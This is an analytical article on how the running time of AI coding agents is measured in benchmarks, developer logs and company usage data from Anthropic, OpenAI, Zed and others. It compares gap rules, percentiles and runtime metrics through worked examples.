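Many benchmarks also limit elapsed time. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data science competitions, gives them 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to read the task, train models and produce an answer. A run that exceeds the limit counts as a timeout even if the agent has already written a submission file. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiment, 19.3% of runs timed out and received no score. Nobody knows how long those runs would have lasted.

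A limit of B seconds leaves room for B / (g + u) steps, where g is the generation time per step and u is the tool time. For Sonnet 5, which spent 27% of the time on generation, Amdahl's law implies that doubling generation speed would make room for 16% more steps. On DABStep, where generation took up to 98% of the time, the gain would be up to 96%. Under a time limit, fast models therefore gain the most on tasks with quick tools.

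*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives an example with a three-hour limit. The model Hy4 needs a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6-sol. But Hy4 typically completes fewer than 80 steps in three hours, at more than two minutes each, so it will usually run out of time on a task that needs 100 steps, even if it chooses each step well.

Changing the time limit can change which agent looks better. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that most of the gap between two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2, disappeared when Terminal-Bench's time limits were raised by a factor of up to 32. Many tasks remained unsolved at the largest limit, even though few runs were still timing out. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 tied with OpenAI's Astra at a quarter of the full time limit and led by 10 points at the full limit.

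Agents may also behave differently when they know about a limit. With a stated limit of four hours, Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped work on OWE-Bench's aircraft design task after about an hour. Some agents instead kept working on that task past their best design and submitted a worse one. In Wiedmann and colleagues' galaxy task, agents given no extra information did worse when the limit rose from 5 to 20 minutes. Their average R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, fell from −0.43 to −0.71. The researchers suspect that the extra time let agents go further with a wrong approach.

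Timing only active work can remove some of the distortion. *CheckerBench* (2026) compares agents after 10 to 50 minutes of model responses and tool execution, excluding queues and maintenance pauses. Models are therefore not penalised for a busy server, though they are still penalised for generating text slowly. *CheckerBench* applied these cut-offs to finished runs, so the agents could not pace themselves for the shorter times.

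*OpenHarmony Bench* (2026) reports the average time per task for agents that build apps, but warns against comparing times from different machines because the times include local builds. It also notes that an agent that fails early can look fast because it does less work.

Limiting steps instead of minutes would keep server speed from affecting the comparison. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, a cap of 50 steps would leave GPT-6-astra with 22 solved tasks and GPT-5.6-sol with 14, while no other model would have more than ten. But Wiedmann and colleagues chose a time limit because steps are so unequal. One step may involve reading a short file, while another involves training a scientific model.

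## What developers' own logs show

Agents in timed benchmarks never wait for a person, so researchers use the logs that coding agents save on developers' machines to measure how much of a real run is spent waiting. The TraceLab logs that Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026 cover 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions, with about 357,000 steps, from 43 developers over roughly eight months.

### From timestamps to durations

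The logs give a time for each event, but working out what happened between two events takes a set of rules. Here is how Zhu and colleagues' rules would apply to a shortened version of the auth.ts job, followed by the developer's lunch:

| Time | Event in the log | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The developer sends a message | |
| 12:00:05 | The model asks to run the tests | 5 s of generation |
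| 12:00:25 | The test results come back | 20 s of tool time |
| 12:00:30 | The model reports that it is done | 5 s of generation |
| 12:40:30 | The developer sends another message | 40 min of human waiting |

Generation runs from the latest input, a message or a tool result, to the model's last output in that step, including any time the request spent in a queue. Human waiting runs from the previous event of any kind to the developer's next message. Zhu and colleagues call it "human thinking", although the developer may have been reading the agent's work, in a meeting or asleep.

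The researchers measure tool time differently for the two products. Codex logs how long each tool ran, and they use that figure. For Claude Code, they subtract the time of the call from the time of the result. If a developer takes nine minutes to approve a command, the wait probably counts as tool time in Claude Code but may not in Codex.

According to the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, tool time is the sum of all calls, so the shares below can add up to slightly more than 100% when work overlaps.

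### Sessions are mostly waiting for the developer

Across all the sessions, 92.3% of elapsed time was spent waiting for the human. The average session stayed open for 8.2 hours and contained about 40 minutes of generation and tool time.

The median session lasted 5.1 minutes and had only one turn, so it contained no waiting between turns. The average of 92% waiting comes from a small number of sessions that people left open for days. At the 99th percentile, a session lasted 206.5 hours, or more than eight days. The pauses are also uneven, with a median of 1.4 minutes and a mean of 46.7 minutes.

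Zhu and colleagues also recalculated the shares with every pause capped at one hour, so that a 14-hour night counts as 60 minutes. This removed about five-sixths of the waiting time and lowered its share to 64.3%. The last row below follows from their averages:

| How pauses count | Average session | Human waiting | Generation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 8.2 h | 92.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
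| Up to one hour each | 1.8 h | 64.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% |
| Not at all | about 40 min | 0% | 41% | 59% |

The agents did the same work in all three rows. The researchers capped pauses at one hour because of the cache that saves a model from reprocessing the conversation. The cached copy is almost always gone after an hour, so a longer pause adds little to the cost of resuming. They did not intend the cap to estimate when a developer stopped paying attention, and a 40-minute lunch still counts in full.

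Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their agents' logs. To calculate session time, they drop every idle period longer than two minutes. The two rules treat the same pause very differently:

| Pause | Capped at one hour | Dropped if over two minutes |
|---|---|---|
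| 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 0 |
| 14 hours | 1 hour | 0 |

Baumann and colleagues found that once long pauses were removed, session time closely tracked the time agents spent on their turns. A strict gap rule can therefore make session time approximate how long the agent ran. The rule has to be applied with care, though, because a ten-minute build can leave the same gap in a log as a ten-minute coffee break.

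Two much larger traces also show that sessions are mostly idle. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026, covering 13.5 million sessions and 3.2 million people. In sessions with more than one turn, a median of 80.1% of the time was spent waiting for the user. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied one day's use of another coding agent, in which the median session was executing for 20% of its lifetime.

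Those are shares for the median session, whereas TraceLab's 92.3% is a share of total hours across all sessions, so the similarity between the numbers means little. The sessions also differ in that at least half of TraceLab's have a single turn, compared with 6% of Copilot's.

### Typical turns and long turns

Leaving out the time between turns gives a better idea of how long agents run after each request. TraceLab's developers started about 39,000 turns, which lasted 2,783 hours in total:

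| Per turn | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean | Share of all turn time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole turn | 38.3 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | 4.3 min | |
| Generation | 28.8 s | 3.7 min | 13.6 min | 1.7 min | 41.0% |
| Tools | 0.3 s | 2.3 min | 34.4 min | 2.5 min | 59.8% |

At the median, generation takes almost a hundred times as long as running tools, but at the 99th percentile, tools take two and a half times as long as generation. Short turns therefore seem to consist mostly of the model writing, and long turns mostly of tools running.

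Each row is sorted separately, so the turn with the median tool time is usually not the turn with the median generation time. At the median, the parts add up to 29.1 seconds, nine seconds less than the median turn. At the 99th percentile, they add up to 48 minutes, four minutes more than the 99th-percentile turn. Similarly, if one turn had ten minutes of generation and no tools, and another had ten minutes of tools and almost no generation, the maximums would add up to 20 minutes even though each turn lasted only about ten. The table therefore doesn't show how the time in a 44-minute turn was divided.

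The totals are more reliable. Half of all turns last 38.3 seconds or less, so together they account for at most 7% of turn time. The 59.8% tool share therefore almost entirely reflects the longer half.

Tool time is even more concentrated. Half the turns have no more than 0.3 seconds of it, and nine-tenths have no more than 2.3 minutes. The mean is 2.5 minutes, so the tenth of turns with the most tool time must account for at least three-fifths of the total. Tools take most of the time over a month of logs, even though the model spends most of an ordinary request writing.

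### A few slow calls

The same pattern appears among individual tool calls. In TraceLab, calls that last over a minute make up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. In Claude Code, 70% of calls finish in under a second, and together they take less than 1% of tool time.

Many of the slow calls run programs. SyFI's *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026) covers the commands that agents run in a shell, a text interface to a computer. Python accounts for 3.7% of the programs that Claude Code started this way, but more than half of their total run time. For Codex, the figures are 10.0% and 35.7%. Commands that list files or search text finish quickly.

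Copilot's tool calls are similarly uneven in duration, even though its users are a far larger and more varied group. Liu and colleagues report a median of 166 milliseconds and a mean of 16.7 seconds. The mean is much higher because terminal commands average 68 seconds and builds average 78, although most of them finish within a few seconds.

Failed commands take up some of that time. At the 95th percentile, a failed terminal command in Copilot takes 48 times as long as a successful one. A long wait may therefore mean that an agent started a demanding task, or that it ran a command that got stuck.

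Codex and Claude Code handle slow commands differently, which makes their logs hard to compare. Codex leaves a long command running in the background and checks on it with a tool called write_stdin, which can also send input to the command or interrupt it. Zhu and colleagues could time 253,391 Codex tool calls from start to finish. These calls took 418.1 hours in total, and write_stdin accounted for 314.6 of those hours.

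The write_stdin calls lasted about 19 seconds on average. Codex could therefore log a ten-minute test suite as about 30 short calls, while Claude Code would log it as one ten-minute call. This is probably one reason calls of over a minute make up 92% of Claude Code's tool time but only 61% of Codex's. It also means the same wait can add one step to a Claude Code run but dozens to a Codex run.

### Are long turns mostly waiting?

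At least for Codex, there is fairly good evidence that an agent spends most of its running time waiting for a computer. Three-quarters of the timed tool hours went on write_stdin, and Codex's own execution timer accounts for nearly all of that time, so approvals and other delays can explain little of it.

The unexplained 18.6% of Codex's tool time comes to 77.8 hours, and 64.1 of those hours come from the tool that starts commands. The median delay is 0.13 seconds, but one call in a hundred is delayed by ten seconds or more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause the delays, because commands are the kind of action most likely to need one, but their logs can't confirm it.

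The conclusion is much less certain for Claude Code, because its tool time includes more than running programs. For example, it includes the time subagents spend reasoning, and in Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of sessions.

Claude Code also has a tool for asking the user a question. The answer comes back as a tool result, so the turn continues while the developer decides, and the wait counts as tool time under Zhu and colleagues' rules. Such questions made up only 0.4% of the tool calls that Baumann and colleagues recorded across all agents. But if each took five minutes to answer (an invented figure), they would add just over a second to the average call, or about 7% of the 18.4 seconds that Zhu and colleagues measured.

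A larger release of TraceLab makes it possible to check how much this matters. By late July 2026 the collection had grown to 8,058 sessions from 52 people, and SyFI TraceLab gives separate totals for the two products:

| | Tool time | Generation time | Tools' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 2,400 h | about 1,300 h | 65% |
| Codex | 676 h | 618 h | 52% |

If 550 of Claude Code's 2,400 hours of tool time, a little under a quarter, were really subagents reasoning, then generation would make up half of Claude Code's hours. That is not far-fetched, given the 17% that subagents took in Zheng and colleagues' Haiku runs, although part of that was the subagents' own tool calls.

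Codex's tool time is only slightly ahead to begin with. Part of the gap between the products may also come from how Zhu and colleagues measure tool time, because they include delays around a call for Claude Code but not for Codex.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify a subagent's work. Chang and colleagues list waiting for a subagent among the reasons a session may be idle. Ten minutes of a subagent's reasoning could therefore count as tool time in one study and idle time in another, even though a model was generating text throughout.

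Some generation time is spent summarizing the conversation rather than working on the task. When a conversation nears the limit of how much text the model can take in, the agent has the model write a summary and continues from that, a process called compaction. It happened in 9.7% of TraceLab's sessions, usually in the middle of a turn. In the Copilot turns where it occurred, it took a median of 22% of the turn's time. Long turns are more likely to need compaction, so their generation time probably overstates how long the model worked on the task.

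The logs support a narrower claim, that the agent the developer was talking to was not writing anything during most of the time in long turns. Whether that time was idle depends on what the agent was waiting for.

### The same pattern in 3.2 million people's use

Liu and colleagues appear to contradict these findings. They conclude that Copilot sessions are overwhelmingly limited by the speed of the model. In sessions with more than one turn, the model took a median of 13.7% of the time and tools took 2.0%, almost the reverse of TraceLab's result.

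Much of the conflict comes from the choice of average. Suppose nine sessions each have 50 seconds of generation and one second of tool use, and a tenth has five minutes of generation and a 30-minute build, ignoring the time between turns. The median session spends 2% of its time on tools, but tools take 71% of the ten sessions' combined time. A faster model would therefore do the most to speed up the typical session, even though the build accounts for most of the total time.

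Judging by Copilot's averages, this seems to be happening in its data too. An average turn has 7.6 tool calls averaging 16.7 seconds each, or about 127 seconds of tool time, which is 32% of the average turn's 396 seconds. This estimate is crude because some calls overlap with each other or with the model's writing. It is far above 2% but well below TraceLab's 59.8%, so real differences between the two groups probably remain.

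Lengths of turns vary between traces as well. Baumann and colleagues' percentiles cover only Claude Code:

| Trace | Median turn | Mean | 90th percentile | Further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceLab, June release | 38 s | 4.3 min | 6.4 min | 43.9 min (99th) |
| TraceLab, July data | 26 s | 3.7 min | 5.5 min | 37.1 min (99th) |
| Copilot | 63 s | 6.6 min | 6.5 min | |
| SWE-chat | about 20 s | | under 1.5 min | 55 min (99.9th) |

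Every median turn length is about a minute or less, but the longest turns differ much more. In TraceLab's June release, one turn in a hundred lasted at least 43.9 minutes, while in SWE-chat only about one turn in a thousand reached 55 minutes.

Copilot's mean turn duration is above its 90th percentile, so more than nine in ten turns are shorter than the mean. Means are similarly unhelpful in SWE-chat. Turns that began with a request to write code averaged 6.3 minutes, and those about understanding or testing code averaged 3.5 minutes. Both means are far above the 90th percentile for Claude Code, either because a few turns were very long or because the means also cover other agents.

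### What 43 developers can represent

Zhu and colleagues collected TraceLab from their own group's everyday research and development at the University of Washington's SyFI lab. People who build and test computer systems run many slow experiments, which fits the large share of time that Python programs take. A team that mostly edits web pages would probably have faster tools and spend a smaller share of time running them, even if its agents were equally independent.

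Although the group is small, its logs are detailed enough to show how a turn's time divides up and which kinds of call are slow. A few slow calls account for most of the tool time, and this pattern is probably not specific to one lab, since Copilot's calls have almost the same mean duration and a similarly small median.

The logs are less reliable for exact shares and extreme values. Only about 39 of the roughly 39,000 turns lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a couple of people with unusually slow experiments could have produced most of them. The logs also come from a single lab, so they can't show how often people elsewhere approve commands by hand or how long they leave a session open overnight.

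The larger traces also have gaps. Liu and colleagues' data cover one week in the United States and include Copilot use only in two Microsoft code editors. The data contain no message text, so the researchers can't tell whether a long turn accomplished anything. SWE-chat has 589 users, but about 16% of its sessions come from the code repository of Entire, the company whose tool records them. It also misses some failures, because the tool saves a session's log when the developer commits code (saves a version of it to the project's history). If a developer discards everything the agent wrote, the run may never enter the data, however long it lasted.

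## What company usage data show about typical and extreme runs

The logs from 43 developers contain too few very long runs to show much about them. Companies that sell coding agents have records of millions of turns, enough to track rare ones from week to week. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures from such records in 2026, but Anthropic timed single turns, while OpenAI added up all the agent time each person generated in a day.

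### What Anthropic times

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measures the time from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The data cover interactive Claude Code sessions and exclude runs started by a script.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then slipped from mid-January. A comparison later in the study lists it as about 42 minutes.

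The study's main text doesn't specify whether a turn includes time spent waiting for the user to approve a command, or what happens when a laptop goes to sleep mid-turn. A permission prompt isn't among the three events that end the timing, so on a literal reading the wait counts. If so, switching to automatic approval shortens measured turns even though it gives the agent more freedom. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions, so growing trust could lower the measured turn length.

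A few timing errors can raise the 99.9th percentile of turn length while barely changing the median. For example, if one turn in 2,000 spanned a night while the laptop slept, and the clock kept running, those turns would make up half of everything above the 99.9th percentile.

### Why the median stays still while the tail moves

Suppose people make 100,000 turns in a day, 99,000 of them quick requests and 1,000 of them big jobs. The median describes the quick requests and the 99.9th percentile describes the big jobs, so doubling the length of every big job would double the 99.9th percentile without changing the median.

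Typical and extreme runs don't necessarily come from different people. Someone who gives an agent a two-hour job on Monday may spend the rest of the week asking what an error message means or telling it to go ahead with a plan. That person's median turn would still last well under a minute.

Anthropic has another explanation for the flat median. Claude Code was growing fast, and new users have less experience and are less willing to leave the agent alone. Their short turns could offset longer ones from longer-term users. This is plausible, but the median would also be flat if typical users had not changed their habits.

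New users can move the 99.9th percentile as well. Here is what happens if 1 turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes and newcomers then add an equal number of short turns:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All turns | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Turns over 45 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| Their share | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Turns above the 99.9th percentile | 100 | 200 |
| 99.9th percentile | 45 min | about 31 min |

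The earlier users have not changed their behavior. The percentile falls because 200 turns must now lie above it instead of 100, and the second hundred are shorter than 45 minutes.

How far the cut-off falls depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. In Claude Code records that jellyfishresearch collected from companies in 2026, the 99th percentile of turn length was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94, so a tenth as many turns exceeded a length about 3.5 times as great. If the tail follows a power law between those points, the chance that a turn lasts longer than t is proportional to t^−α, with α = 1 / log₁₀(94/27), or about 1.85. Doubling the number of turns that must lie above the cut-off then divides the cut-off by 2^(1/α), or 1.46, which lowers it from 45 minutes to 31.

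Anthropic suggests two possible causes for the decline after mid-January. It reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and the larger, more varied group may have contributed to the decline. People may also have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work when they returned from the holidays.

The actual decline was much smaller than in the example, from a little over 45 minutes to about 42. Under the same power law, this could happen if newcomers sent as many messages as existing users but had turns of over 42 minutes about three-quarters as often. Newcomers could also have been more cautious than that if they sent fewer messages, or if existing users' turns kept getting longer and offset part of the decline. A chart that pools all users doesn't show which explanation is correct.

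The same arithmetic can raise the 99.9th percentile without any long turn getting longer. If people sent half as many short requests, perhaps because they had learned to put several into one message, it would rise from 45 minutes to roughly 65. Following a fixed group of users, such as everyone who joined in the same month, would remove most of the effect of newcomers, but not the effect of users sending fewer short requests.

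### Does smooth growth rule out better models?

In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that autonomy depends on more than what models can do, because otherwise the percentile should jump at each launch. It suggests other factors contributed, such as experienced users coming to trust the tool, people attempting more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code itself.

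The conclusion is modest and probably right, but the line's smoothness is weak evidence for it, because a sudden improvement in a model can also produce a smooth line. One reason is that the chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which would turn an overnight jump of ten minutes into a rise of about 1.4 minutes a day for a week. That rise would still look like a steep step on a chart covering several months, so averaging can't explain the whole pattern.

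Gradual adoption can account for a lot more. Suppose a new model takes the 99.9th percentile straight from 25 minutes to 45 for anyone who uses it, but people switch over bit by bit. With the power law from before, the percentile for all turns together would be:

| Share of turns on the new model | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 min |
| 25% | 31 min |
| 50% | 36 min |
| 75% | 41 min |
| 100% | 45 min |

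That is close to a straight line, even though the new model's capability never changed. If users also need a few weeks to learn what a new model can handle, the line is even smoother.

Splitting the data by model would help, and jellyfishresearch did this for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7 it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. jellyfishresearch concludes that the new model lengthened the longest runs. But 90 minutes is within the range for Opus 4.6, so the chart better supports a burst of experimentation than a lasting gain. Early adopters are also unlikely to be typical users, and the 99.9th percentile is calculated from few turns early on.

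Even Anthropic's chart may contain a jump. According to the newsletter Latent Space, it shows a dip followed by a rebound when Opus 4.6 was released. That would be some evidence that model capability affects run length, but the release came only about two weeks before the study, so there is very little data from after it.

The dip is better evidence for Anthropic's view than the smooth rise. The longest turns got shorter for a while after mid-January even though no model had been withdrawn, so something other than capability must have changed the figure. It could have been the mix of users, the kind of work or the speed of the service.

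Anthropic also draws a stronger conclusion, that there is a "deployment overhang" in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on a comparison between METR's finding, which credited Opus 4.5 with tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, and the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasts about 42 minutes. As Anthropic notes, the first figure is human time and the second is run time. The gap between them therefore can't show how much autonomy is going unused.

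Its more relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff gave the agent more freedom and got better results, which is a reason to think the overhang is real at Anthropic, although models also improved over those months. The evidence is weaker for everyone else because Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well.

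### What one turn in a thousand stands for

Anthropic says it focuses on the longest turns because they reveal the most ambitious uses and show where autonomy is heading. If most people's requests are short and stay short, a change in what agents can do will appear in the longest turns before it appears in the median.

The 1 in 1,000 turns above the 99.9th percentile may come from a few extreme users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found about four turns in a typical session. At that rate, a turn above the 99.9th percentile occurs about once every 250 sessions.

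The 99.9th percentile also doesn't show how many people produced the longest turns. If 1,000 people make 100 turns each, 100 of the turns lie above that percentile. They could come from 100 people with one long turn each, which would suggest that a tenth of users now sometimes leave the agent alone for that long, or from two people with 50 each. Anthropic's main text gives no count of the people who produced these turns.

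A long turn is not always an ambitious one. In a small sample of turns above the 99.9th percentile, jellyfishresearch found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test service to finish. Another was checking on something every ten minutes and producing no output, which the analysis describes as closer to a bot than an agent.

Still, long turns contain more work on average. In the same records, turns above the 99.9th percentile averaged 0.404 commits, about 20 times as many as turns in the bottom 90%, and 11 times as many merged pull requests (sets of changes that a team has accepted into its code). jellyfishresearch presents this as a more than proportional gain, but these long turns lasted at least 94 minutes each. If turns in the bottom 90% averaged two minutes (an assumption, since only their percentiles are available), the long turns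 produced less than half as many commits per minute.

The rise from 25 to 45 minutes is decent evidence that some people were leaving Claude Code alone for longer by the end of 2025. It doesn't show how many people did so, or how much of the extra time was work. Anthropic acknowledges that its measure combines the effects of task difficulty, user behaviour and product efficiency, which it can't measure separately. The data also come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

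### Newer figures for turns

Anthropic's later study reports actions and words per prompt rather than minutes, so it doesn't update the 45-minute figure. The most recent timings come from companies that track several agents or many customers.

Zed makes a code editor in which people can run agents from different companies. Its public dashboard, *Agent Metrics* (2026), measures the time from when a user sends a request to when the agent completes its response. The November 2026 edition covers 6.4 million turns with 15 agents. Among the ten most used agents, GitHub Copilot had the lowest median response time, at 33.9 seconds. In the June edition, medians for ten agents ranged from 37 to 80 seconds, and 90th percentiles ranged from about 4 to 10.5 minutes.

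| Data | Median turn | 90th percentile | 99th | 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code, to early 2026 | 45 s | | | 42 to 45 min |
| jellyfishresearch, Claude Code, 2026 | 1 min | | 27 min | 94 min |
| Zed, Claude, June 2026 | 63 s | 7.3 min | | |
| Zed, Codex, June 2026 | 55 s | 6.6 min | | |

The medians are surprisingly close, given how different the users are, but this is partly because of how jellyfishresearch measures time. It counts in whole minutes and adds one to the difference between the first minute and the last, so a ten-second turn counts as one minute. Its median of one minute is the lowest value this method can produce.

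The 99.9th percentiles differ widely. The 94-minute figure comes from later months and from companies' staff, so some of the difference from Anthropic's figure may be real. But it also includes stretches in which Claude Code was inactive, and jellyfishresearch didn't try to separate runs started by a person from runs started by a script, because its records don't label them directly. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't establish that the longest turns doubled again in the spring.

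Zed's data come only from users who agreed to share them, and they don't cover runs above the 90th percentile. Even the 90th percentile can change quickly. *Introducing Zed's Agent Stats*, from daily.dev, reports that it rose from 294 to 425 seconds for Claude Sonnet in three weeks, or by 44%. Slower servers or harder requests could explain the rise, but the timings alone can't distinguish between them.

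### OpenAI adds up a person's day

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's own records to study how people work with Codex. For each person who was active on a given day, they calculated how long that person's agents ran in total:

1. Within each turn, add up the time taken by every completed exchange between Codex and the model, plus the gaps between responses, which include tool calls.
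2. Remove any gap longer than 30 minutes.
3. Add together all the turns the person started that day, including turns that ran side by side.

They left out turns that were not interactive, such as those in a batch script.

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran 2.5 hours of Codex turns. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of turns a day, nearly 88% more than on 7 April. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports more than 60 hours a day for these users.

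A total of 71 hours in a day is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, or seven agents running for ten hours each. Johnston and colleagues also counted the turns people had running at once, including only those that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In one week, 28.6% of OpenAI's users had five or more turns running at once at some point. Among individual customers, 63.9% never had more than one.

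A day's total can exceed 24 hours even without parallel work, because the method credits a turn's full length to the day it began. If someone starts a turn at six in the evening and it runs for 30 hours without a long gap, all 30 hours count toward the first day.

These totals don't show how long any agent ran without human input. Two and a half hours could be one long turn or 150 one-minute turns. If turns averaged 4.3 minutes, as Zhu and colleagues found in developers' logs, that time would cover about 35 turns, an ordinary day of sending requests and reading replies.

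The 71 hours are harder to explain that way. Reaching that total with 4.3-minute turns would take almost 1,000 turns a day, and nobody types that many messages. Someone who sent 200 messages a day would need turns averaging 21 minutes. Unless the total includes turns that subagents ran, the heaviest users must be leaving agents alone for fairly long stretches as well as running several at once.

Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's staff are not typical users, since they have no usage limits and know the models well. Outside the company, daily totals are substantially lower and the median user runs Codex only intermittently. The 99th percentile is growing there too, by about 25% among organisations' users and 50% among individuals over the period they studied.

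### What happens to a 35-minute build

The second step in OpenAI's method is a gap rule, which treats any silence in the log longer than 30 minutes as idle time. Johnston and colleagues chose this cut-off because such gaps often come from agents that are paused or waiting for the user. But a log can also go silent because a program is running.

Suppose an agent works for five minutes, starts a build, then works for another five minutes once the build is done. The table compares OpenAI's rule with the two-minute rule that Baumann and colleagues use for sessions:

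| Build | Elapsed time | Gaps over 30 min removed | Gaps over 2 min removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes, one silent wait | 35 min | 35 min | 10 min |
| 35 minutes, one silent wait | 45 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| 35 minutes, agent checks every minute | 45 min | 45 min | 45 min |

OpenAI's rule completely removes a gap longer than 30 minutes instead of trimming it to 30. Making a 25-minute build ten minutes slower therefore makes the recorded run 25 minutes shorter.

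The last row is probably the usual case for Codex, because it tends to check on slow commands. Every check produces a response, so the whole build counts. A 35-minute wait can therefore count as 35 minutes or as nothing, depending on how the agent waits.

The 30-minute rule removes nights and long meetings but keeps most of the short delays in a working day, so the total can also include time agents spend waiting for people. A developer who runs four agents, each of which waits ten minutes for approval three times a day, adds two hours of waiting to the total, compared with the median employee's entire total of 2.5 hours.

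Website analysts have a similar problem when they group clicks into visits, and they commonly end a visit after 30 minutes without a click. The cut-off is easier for them to choose because only the visitor can click, so a long gap usually means the visitor has left, and a bad cut-off mainly affects the number of visits. With agents, either the person or the computer can cause the gap, and the cut-off changes the number of hours counted.

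A better rule would use the reason for a gap instead of its length. This is possible in principle, because Claude Code's optional tracing can already time permission waits separately from tools. If a company has only timestamps, it would be most useful to publish the same total under several cut-offs. If a ten-minute rule reduced 71 hours to 68, the choice of cut-off would hardly matter, but if it reduced the total to 30, most of the heaviest users' agent time would be long gaps.

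### Three agent-workdays for each human one

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, with a workday set at eight hours. Before June, total agent runtime had been below total human labour.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 eight-hour days into 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday. One agent running day and night would supply 24 hours, so the figure amounts to about one such agent per researcher. If the total includes weekend runs but weekends don't count as human labour, a 40-hour week corresponds to 124 agent-hours out of a possible 168, or about three-quarters of an agent per researcher.

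OpenAI doesn't define runtime in the post. It may have used the method from the Codex study, with the 30-minute rule, but it doesn't say so. It's also unclear whether runtime includes the time subagents spend working. eWeek, relying on another outlet, reports that it does, but OpenAI's own remark about including subagents refers to a separate chart of how many agents researchers run at once. A request that starts ten subagents for an hour would add one hour if subagents are excluded and as many as 11 if they are included.

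The definition is especially important for research work. OpenAI notes that its researchers increasingly use agents to monitor runs that can last for days, such as model training. An agent that checked a training run every ten minutes and reported any problems would produce three agent-workdays in 24 hours, almost all of the 3.1, because the 30-minute rule counts every gap. If it checked every 40 minutes instead, the rule would exclude nearly all of its time. In both cases, the agent might write only a few hundred words and make almost no decisions.

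Heavy users can also dominate the figure because it is a ratio of totals. In a team of ten people who each work eight hours, nine could run 12 agent-hours a day and the tenth 140. The team would total 248 agent-hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays per person, although nine of the ten used only 1.5.

OpenAI's spending data suggest that agent use among its researchers is lopsided. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The top tenth alone contributes more than $700 to the average per researcher. Runtime may be less skewed than spending, but it probably isn't even.

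OpenAI calls these workdays "of effort", a phrase it repeats in *The work now within reach*, which argues that more capable models will lead customers to buy more. "Of runtime" would be more accurate, because an agent may do much more work in an hour than a person, since models write quickly, or much less, if it is waiting for an experiment. The hours may not be unsupervised either. OpenAI found that, among its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention.

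The figure does show growth fairly well. Runtime rose from less than one agent-workday per human workday to about three in a single summer, and a change that large would show up even under a loose definition, as long as the definition stayed the same throughout. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson also finds rapid growth in the value of researchers' agent use at customer prices. More expensive models could raise that value without adding any hours, so this finding supports the trend but doesn't confirm its size.

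### Why the companies' figures can't be compared

Put side by side, Anthropic's 45 minutes and OpenAI's 71 hours might suggest that Codex runs almost a hundred times longer than Claude Code. They measure different things in different groups of people:

| | Anthropic's turn study | OpenAI's Codex study | OpenAI's research post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it times | One turn | All of a person's turns in a day | All agents in the research organisation |
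| Whose use | Everyone using Claude Code interactively | Staff and customers, reported separately | Research staff |
| Parallel turns | Each counts separately | Added together | Apparently added together |
| Long silences | Not stated in the main text | Removed if over 30 min | Not stated |
| Typical value | 45 s | 2.5 h (staff) | 3.1 workdays (a ratio of totals) |
| Extreme value | 45 min for 1 turn in 1,000 | 71 h for 1 employee in 100 | None |

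Even for the same people using the same product, whose agents appear more independent could depend on the measure. Suppose Ana runs three agents in parallel and gives each 20 six-minute jobs. Ben gives one agent a two-hour job, then asks it ten questions that each take a minute to answer.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | 6 min | 1 min |
| Longest turn | 6 min | 2 h |
| Agent time in the day | 6 h | 2 h 10 min |

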